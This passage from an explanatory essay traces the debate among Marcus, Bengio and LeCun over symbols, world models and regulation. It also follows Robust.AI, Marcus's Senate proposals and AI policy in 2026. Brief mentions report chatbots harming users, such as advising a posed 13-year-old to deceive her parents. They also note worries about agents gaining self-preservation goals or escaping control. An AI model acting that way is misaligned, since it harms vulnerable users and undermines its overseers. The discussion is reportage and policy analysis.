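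Convolution also turned out to be dispensable with enough training data. In 2020 Google researchers tested a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. LeCun was right that learning can replace this kind of structure, but the replacement used far more data, and Geometric Intelligence had set out to reduce the amount of data needed.

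### Bengio and System 2

The Montreal debate, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, took place at Mila, Bengio's research institute, on 23 December 2019. According to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), Bengio and Marcus found common ground on hybrid systems but differed on terminology and history. They already agreed about the main weakness of existing networks. Bengio had written that year that machine learning methods seemed weak at generalising beyond their training data. A year earlier, he had said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, as Marcus noted in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018).

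Bengio described the goal with terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made popular. System 1 is fast and intuitive, like recognising a face, and System 2 is slow and deliberate, like planning a route through an unfamiliar city. Deep learning had done well at System 1. To reach System 2, Bengio proposed to build on attention, a technique that his group had introduced for machine translation in 2014. An attention mechanism compares a query q with a set of keys kᵢ, each attached to a value vᵢ, and returns a weighted mixture of the values:

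output = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

A key works rather like the name of a variable. The network that learned to copy even numbers failed on 15. With attention, if each key marks a digit's position and each value holds the digit, a query for the fourth position returns whatever digit is there, even a 1 that never appeared there in training. Either the designer must separate position from content or the network must learn to, and the attention weights are never exactly 0 or 1. Even so, this comes close to an operation over variables, and gradient descent can train every part of it.

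Bengio also suggested that deliberate thought attends to only a few things at a time, much as a sentence mentions only a few concepts. With Anirudh Goyal and others, he built a network of separate modules that compete for attention, so that only the relevant ones update at each step. The researchers trained it to reproduce a string of digits after 50 blank steps. It could still do so after 200, where a standard recurrent network failed, so it extrapolated in a simple way without a symbolic component.

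In a lecture twelve days before the debate, Bengio had explained why he did not want to just attach classical symbolic AI to a neural network. He wanted to keep large-scale learning, the handling of uncertainty, and concepts grounded in perception. He also thought searching through possible lines of reasoning was hopeless without learned intuition to guide it. Marcus was sympathetic to much of this work but doubted it would be enough.

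Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Marcus had long distinguished networks that implement symbolic operations from networks that do without them. If attention implements variables, its success is not evidence against his view. But this makes his view hard to test, since he can say that any network that reasons well is manipulating symbols. A fairer test is whether the network's operation works for every value of a variable, as it does in an ordinary program.

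### What "deep learning" means

After the debate Marcus published a post called "The Deep Learning Pivot", complaining that Bengio was widening the term "deep learning" to include the kind of system Marcus had been recommending. Bengio replied the same day, and the exchange continued into January. The definition mattered to both men because it determined whether Marcus's criticisms had been right about deep learning or only about an early version of it.

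Marcus had some evidence on his side. His standard example was the multilayer perceptron, the plain layered network he used in his binary-number experiment. A 2016 textbook that Bengio co-wrote calls it the quintessential deep learning model. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, also ended a 2015 review in *Nature* by calling for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols.

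But the same review described networks with added memory that were tackling tasks normally thought to need symbol manipulation, and attention had been introduced a year earlier. LeCun defined the field as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions" in November 2018, according to The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*. So the field was never limited to the networks Marcus criticised, and Bengio did not redefine it in 2019 to win an argument.

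Marcus's complaint is stronger when applied to predictions. If deep learning means anything that gradient descent can train, then the prediction "deep learning will reach human-level AI" rules out very little. It does rule out a system that depends on a component gradients cannot pass through, such as AlphaGo Zero's tree search.

### The programme in *The Next Decade in AI*

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) developed his side of the debate into a research programme. He aimed for robust AI, which would apply its knowledge as reliably as an ordinary adult does. He contrasted this with GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI. Given a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, GPT-2 placed them "at my mom's house". Given a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it gave the total as seventeen. The answers were of the right type, a place and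 a number, but GPT-2 had not kept track of where the clothes were or how many frogs were on the log.

Marcus proposed four remedies, beginning with a hybrid architecture that would combine deep learning with symbolic operations. A microprocessor's instruction for shifting binary digits, for example, works on any digits the first time it is used, because engineers defined it for all of them. One neural network that had learned to add strings of 1s, however, was correct for up to six 1s and failed at seven. Marcus still wanted to include deep learning because symbolic operations do not learn by themselves. Google Search already combined neural language models with a symbolic database of facts. In another of his examples, OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand, a conventional algorithm chose the moves and a neural network controlled the fingers.

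Marcus also wanted machines to have a lot of prior knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. Anyone who knows that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle can apply this to bottles and drinks they have never seen. GPT-2 wrote that the water in a broken bottle "will probably roll".

Marcus's main example of reasoning was Cyc, a project that had been writing common sense down as logic since the 1980s. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, Cyc could work out what Juliet expected other people to believe when she drank the potion. But experts first had to translate the story into logic by hand, and that kind of labour had held symbolic AI back for decades.

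Marcus's last remedy was cognitive models, or world models, which are running records of what exists, where it is and how it changes. A video game keeps such a record for every character. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, kept one for a table of toy blocks and used it to answer questions about them. Marcus's central claim was that systems without such detailed, structured models would "forever resemble GPT-2".

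The working hybrids are the best part of the argument because they show that the combination is useful engineering. The prediction about GPT-2 has held up less well, since its successors handle the dry cleaning and frog examples even though nobody built such a model into them. They may have learned one themselves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it kept an internal record of the board and used it to choose moves. Learned models can also be poor. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on New York taxi routes, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% when they closed 1% of the streets.

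### LeCun's world models

LeCun's alternative appeared in June 2022. LeCun (2022) proposed a complete design for an autonomous agent, with modules for perception, memory, action, cost and control arranged around a world model. The world model uses what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the motion of each leaf on a roadside tree. A JEPA has an encoder E that turns an observation into a shorter, more abstract description, and a predictor P that works only with descriptions. For an observation x, an action a and the next observation y, training reduces

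‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can then leave out the leaves, because nobody can predict them and they don't affect the driving. But an encoder that gives every scene the same description also makes the error zero, and it learns nothing. To prevent this failure, called collapse, training also has to reward descriptions that carry information.

To plan, the agent tries out actions in its world model and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. Every module is differentiable, meaning that small changes inside it change the result smoothly, so the agent can use gradients to improve a plan. LeCun conceded that this may fail when the choices are discrete, such as left or right at a fork, and that the agent might then need other methods, including tree search. The design also includes a cost module that measures something like discomfort and is hard-wired, so training cannot change it.

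That same month LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning answered Marcus directly in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, and that the question was whether a designer has to hard-code this ability or a machine can learn it. They regarded symbols as a cultural invention, like maps and written numbers, that people learn to use through general abilities. They argued that a hard-coded symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck, and that gradient descent could not train it.

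Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, called this a "monumental concession". He said that he had never ruled out learned symbol manipulation, and that a system which learns to use symbols is still a hybrid. He also asked why LeCun would build in six modules and a sense of discomfort but not symbols. Browning and LeCun had not addressed his evidence from infants, who seem to pick up abstract patterns long before they could learn anything from maps or written numbers. That is a real gap in their essay, although the infant experiments cannot show what mechanism infants use to pick up these patterns.

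### Did LeCun come round?

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Marcus collected LeCun's remarks on the limits of LLMs and scaling in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, and said he might as well have written them himself. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* he accused LeCun of endorsing symbol manipulation as if nobody had ever opposed it.

The charge has some merit on symbols, because the 2022 essay is hard to reconcile with the 2015 review's call to replace them. It is weaker on the limits of existing methods. LeCun had told a Stanford audience in early 2018 that deep learning was missing basic principles, and had named planning, memory and knowledge of the world among the unsolved problems. He was already working on prediction from video by then. He and Marcus had agreed for years on many of deep learning's limits, and ChatGPT's success drew more attention to LeCun's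 criticisms.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He has not softened his views. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him telling the audience that "AI sucks". His approach has produced working systems on a modest scale. In 2025 his group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could plan simple pick-and-place tasks for robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun wrote with Lucas Maes and three others, trains a JEPA from raw pixels in a single process. *Causal-JEPA*, another of his recent papers, uses representations of whole objects, which were the first item on the list he rejected in 2017.

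LeCun still disagrees with Marcus about symbols. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that finding an answer by search is "absolutely crucial" and credits the idea to classical AI. But he wants to search a continuous space of abstract representations, and he regards an LLM that writes many candidate answers and picks the best as a very primitive form of search. Marcus wants systems to use explicit variables and rules, and as much existing human knowledge as possible, while LeCun wants the machine to work most things out for itself. Bengio also still focuses on changing how machines learn. He told 80,000 Hours that his current plan for making AI honest requires changing only how developers train it.

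The Riemann proof poses a problem for LeCun's argument, since Claude is an LLM that reasons in tokens. He can fairly answer that his argument was always mainly about the physical world. A robot clearing a kitchen table can't use Lean to check each step, and it has to predict what will happen if it pulls the cloth.

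## How did the critique lead to Rebooting AI, Robust.AI and calls for regulation?

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI* in September 2019, three months before the Montreal debate. Unlike Marcus's 2018 paper, which was largely for researchers, the book was for general readers, and it extended his criticism about generalisation to the question of trust. Marcus and Davis argued that a machine without common sense or a world model may do well on familiar cases, but nobody should rely on it in a home, a hospital or a car, because nobody can tell in advance which unfamiliar cases it will fail on.

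Marcus and Davis thought people overrated AI partly because they credit anything that behaves intelligently with a mind like their own and mistake success on an easy version of a problem for progress on the hard one. People also assume that a system that works some of the time will soon work all of the time. Marcus and Davis called this mistake the robustness gap, and it became the basis of Marcus's case for regulation.

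### The lost pocketbook

The chapter on reading uses a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy called Almanzo finds a pocketbook full of money and asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, snatches the pocketbook and counts the bills twice. Then he says with relief that the boy didn't steal any. Marcus and Davis ask whether Thompson knew his money was missing before Almanzo spoke, and whether all of it was still there.

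A child can answer both questions, although the passage states neither answer. Thompson checks his pocket only after Almanzo's question, so he must have thought the pocketbook was there until then. He counts the money because a closed pocketbook doesn't show whether any is missing, and his relief means the total was right. To follow the scene, a reader has to track where the pocketbook is and what each person believes about it. Marcus and Davis saw no sign that the reading systems of 2019 tracked either.

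As a remedy, *Rebooting AI* proposed that designers start with ways to represent time, space, causality, objects and people, then add methods of reasoning with incomplete information, and connect these to perception and language. Only then would they add a learning system, which could use all of these. Marcus developed this proposal into his 2020 research programme.

The weakest part of the proposal is its order, with knowledge first and learning second. Cyc had started that way and never reached the stage of learning freely from the world. LLMs did the reverse, and today's chatbots, which learned mostly from text, can answer questions like those about the pocketbook. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus complained that researchers were using massive databases as a poor proxy for understanding the world, but the databases turned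 out to be a much better proxy than he thought.

However, the argument about trust doesn't depend on that remedy. A model can explain why Thompson slapped his pocket and later invent a legal case, and a user who saw the explanation may be more likely to believe the case is real.

### Robust.AI

While writing the book, Marcus decided that robotics would be a good field in which to work on these problems. He founded Robust.AI in 2019 with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, and with Mohamed Amer, Anthony Jules and Henrik Christensen. Marcus was chief executive and Brooks chief technology officer. Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* (2019) described the whole founding team as siding with Marcus in the dispute over innate structure.

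In *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (Crowe, 2019), Marcus said Robust.AI was building a "general-purpose cognitive engine" that combined deep learning and symbolic AI. Other firms already worked on navigation and gripping. Robust.AI planned to add a layer of reasoning on top and license it to robot makers in fields such as construction and delivery. Christensen hoped for a prototype within a year.

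Christensen gave the example of a robot whose vision system can't decide whether an object is a bed or a couch. If the robot knows it is in a living room, it should choose the couch. Probability theory expresses this as

P(couch | image, room) ∝ P(image | couch) × P(couch | room)

if the room affects which furniture is likely to be there but not how a couch looks. Suppose the image fits a bed and a couch equally well, and living rooms contain nineteen couches for every bed. The robot should then be 95% confident that it is looking at a couch.

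This is useful, but it does not require symbol manipulation. A neural network trained on pictures of whole rooms can learn that couches tend to appear near coffee tables. To test the hybrid thesis, Robust.AI would have had to compare its system with such a network. The comparison would preferably use rooms unlike those in the training data, such as a studio flat with a bed beside the television.

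The plan was still intact in October 2020, when *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million* announced a $15 million funding round that brought the company's total to $22.5 million. Marcus, still chief executive, said the company would inject "cognition and common sense" into robots' software. By June 2022 the company had turned to warehouses. *Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace™ & Hardware Product Carter™* (2022) introduced software that customers could use without writing code and a concept for a mobile robot, and noted that more than 80% of warehouses had no automation.

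It is unclear exactly when Marcus left. An undated profile on the website ESGX lists Jules as chief executive and Marcus as executive chairman, while ITPro Today was still calling Marcus chief executive in May 2023. The leadership page of *Collaborative productivity is within reach* (May 2025), a company presentation, lists Jules, Brooks and Christensen but not Marcus. Future in Review's profile *Gary Marcus* still calls him executive chair, and it probably dates from 2024 or later because it credits him with six books. He had certainly stopped running the company well before its robot sold in any numbers.

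That robot, Carter, is a self-driving cart with cameras on all sides that a worker can also steer by hand. *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026) announced in August that customers including DHL Supply Chain had more than 100 Carters at work, and that the number was doubling every six months. Brooks told Heater, in *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, that a robot is only really deployed once customers call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to ask what has gone wrong, and Robust.AI had received one such call.

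Carter is a real product, which Geometric Intelligence never had, but it provides little evidence for or against the hybrid thesis. Warehouses are far more predictable than the homes and busy streets the founders had talked about, and the company maps each warehouse before its robots start work. Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI raises the bar with Grace fleet management software, Carter robot* quotes a company representative calling Grace a recommendation engine and not a decision engine, whereas Marcus had set out to help robots make decisions. The software may well contain rules alongside neural networks, as most commercial robots do, but Robust.AI does not seem to have published any comparison showing what the rules contribute.

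The company's priorities have also moved away from those of its first chief executive. Jules now says it is creating "the world's most valuable dataset for warehouse robotics", whereas Geometric Intelligence, the company it descends from, aimed to need less data. Brooks told Heater that the whole firm had pivoted within months as LLM-based coding agents became useful.

### From science fiction to the Senate

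Marcus was slow to see AI as dangerous. In 2018 he wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed like science fiction, and that his largest fear was that the field would get stuck on the wrong methods. *Rebooting AI* advised readers facing a robot uprising to start by closing the door, because robots had so much trouble with doorknobs.

Marcus changed his mind about risk after ChatGPT made an LLM available to the general public in November 2022, though his opinion of the technology stayed much the same. In *Wired* that December, he predicted that 2023 could bring the first death linked to a chatbot. The following March, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A single case cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, but it was the kind of harm Marcus had in mind, which does not require an intelligent machine.

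That same month he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He explained in a post called "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" that he was less worried about superintelligence than about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable AI in very wide use. He thought the danger would grow with the number of users and with the software's access to the outside world.

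On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported that Marcus and Altman agreed the government needed a new agency for AI. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses through existing bodies.

### How his proposals would work

Marcus set out the details four weeks later in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). He modeled the safety review on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires clinical trials before a company can sell a new medicine. A company that wanted to release a system on a large scale would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Outside experts would examine the case much as academics review a paper, weighing risks against benefits, and could demand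 more data or further safeguards. A small release for research would need little more than registration.

The comparison with medicines is helpful but incomplete, because a drug trial tests one substance against one disease, while people use a chatbot for homework, legal advice and company. Examiners would have to decide which uses to test and how many failures to accept, and Marcus doesn't give a threshold. He also wrote that nobody can predict precisely what these systems will do, so a review could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

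For this reason Marcus wanted a national agency that would keep monitoring AI systems after their release. It would scan new technologies for risks and opportunities, coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in the law. Auditors would check systems already in use for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the government would require companies to cooperate. At the hearing he added that the agency should be able to recall products. He suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point, with separate directors for areas such as chatbots and driverless cars, or cybercrime and foreign disinformation.

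Marcus also wanted the government to license generative systems and require watermarks, hidden patterns in their output that identify where it came from, so that victims or regulators could work out which company was responsible for a harm. But rewriting a text can destroy its watermark, and anyone running a downloaded model can switch watermarking off. He proposed that companies use copyrighted work only with the creator's permission. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose access to such work.

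In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for a neutral, non-profit global agency that would bring governments, companies and academics together to coordinate policy. He later told the Senate that the world might also need a joint research centre for AI safety, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He had first suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, as a way to rescue a field he considered stuck. By 2023 he wanted it to make AI safe, and he still wanted public money for systems that could reason about human values, a task he thought LLMs were badly suited to.

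Marcus was hopeful the day after the hearing, telling Bloomberg Television that he had seen "a lot of seriousness" among the senators. Congress had still not created such an agency when he published *Taming Silicon Valley* in September 2024. Most of the book's proposals extend the ones he made to the Senate, with more on privacy, data rights and holding companies liable for damage. The larger change is in whom he blames and addresses. The earlier works asked researchers to choose better methods, while in this book he describes how technology companies shape public opinion and legislation, and urges citizens to organise and, if necessary, boycott generative AI.

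### Can weak AI be dangerous?

Marcus's critics see a contradiction between his critique of deep learning and his calls for regulation. They argue that if deep learning is as limited as he says, a machine built on it can hardly threaten anyone. He replies that limited systems are dangerous when people use them widely and give them real power, because they fail in ways nobody expects.

Simple arithmetic supports him. The expected harm is roughly

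H = n × p × s

where n is the number of uses, p the chance of a harmful failure in each use, and s the severity of the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000 and has 100 million conversations a day. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers daily. If a new version cuts the failure rate to a tenth but attracts twenty times as many conversations, the number rises to 2,000. Better systems also get more serious work, which increases s. Marcus told the Senate about a chatbot, available to millions of children, that advised someone posing as a girl of 13 on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31.

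So the contradiction is only apparent, but the reply does not cover harm from systems that work well. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network is dangerous because it succeeds. An agent with a goal its developers never intended might make no errors in pursuing it. One can call that agent unreliable, since the developers didn't get what they wanted, but common sense and a better world model would not fix the problem and could make the agent more effective.

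Marcus's replies to the Senate mention deliberate misuse, including cybercrime and "weaponized armies of bots", but the safety review he proposed in 2023 concentrates on large public releases. A company could use a very capable model internally with little more than registration, even though a model that can find new mathematics might also find new ways to attack a computer. The review would be stronger if its requirements depended on what a system can do as well as on how many people use it.

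### LeCun and Bengio on risk

LeCun shares many of Marcus's doubts about LLMs but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. He refused to sign the pause letter, and in June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. The hard-wired costs in his 2022 design are part of this plan, because an agent couldn't choose actions that violated them. He also opposes restrictions on research and on publishing models openly.

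Bengio signed the letter. That June, in a public debate against LeCun in Toronto, he argued that AI research poses an existential threat. A month later he testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Marcus, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Bengio worries most about a capable agent acquiring its own goals, including self-preservation. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, partly as a check on systems that do pursue them.

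Marcus therefore agrees with LeCun that current AI is weak and with Bengio that it needs rules. This position has a practical advantage, because the case for independent testing holds whether AI is weak or strong. But if Bengio is right about capable agents, a regulator trained to look for foolish mistakes will look for the wrong problems.

### Self-regulation in 2026

By September 2026, AI companies were asking for restraint. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that Amodei had published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down, and that President Trump had rejected calls for greater oversight. Marcus distrusted most of the people in this debate. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), he dismissed reassurances from Altman and from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, but he found Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI was more dangerous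 than nuclear weapons no more credible.

The next day, in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he responded to opponents of regulation who said that liability would be enough. He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause but wrote that without suitable regulation "liability is pointless". That goes too far, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go forward under existing law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to show what the company did wrong. Rules on testing and record-keeping make that easier and may prevent some of the harm.

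Technology executives met Trump on 29 September, amid growing concern about models escaping control. Trump's position was that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Marcus gave PBS News an interview the same day, published as *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Six days later, he told Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

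The main framework is a June 2026 executive order under which companies are asked to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This is explicitly not a licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that the government has intervened more forcefully in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

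"Self-regulation" is thus an imprecise name for the American system, because the government has already shown that it can take a product off the market, one of the powers Marcus asked for in 2023. But the system lacks most of the procedure he wanted around that power. Companies have no general duty to present a safety case, and outside experts have no right to demand data. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published standards, neither companies nor the public can tell whether the government stopped a model because it was unsafe or for some other reason.

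### The financial forecasts

Marcus has been less successful at forecasting the industry's finances. In August 2023 he warned that generative AI might turn out to be a "dud", because investors were pricing companies for an enormous market that had yet to appear. He returned to the subject in two Substack posts in November 2026, "The great Generative AI unraveling" on the 13th and "Game over, man?" on the 16th. By then the market had appeared, and sales were too large for the product to be called a dud. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered that month. The company also had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. A stronger reason for scepticism is its $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly thirteen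 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could still fail to earn enough to pay for all that computing.
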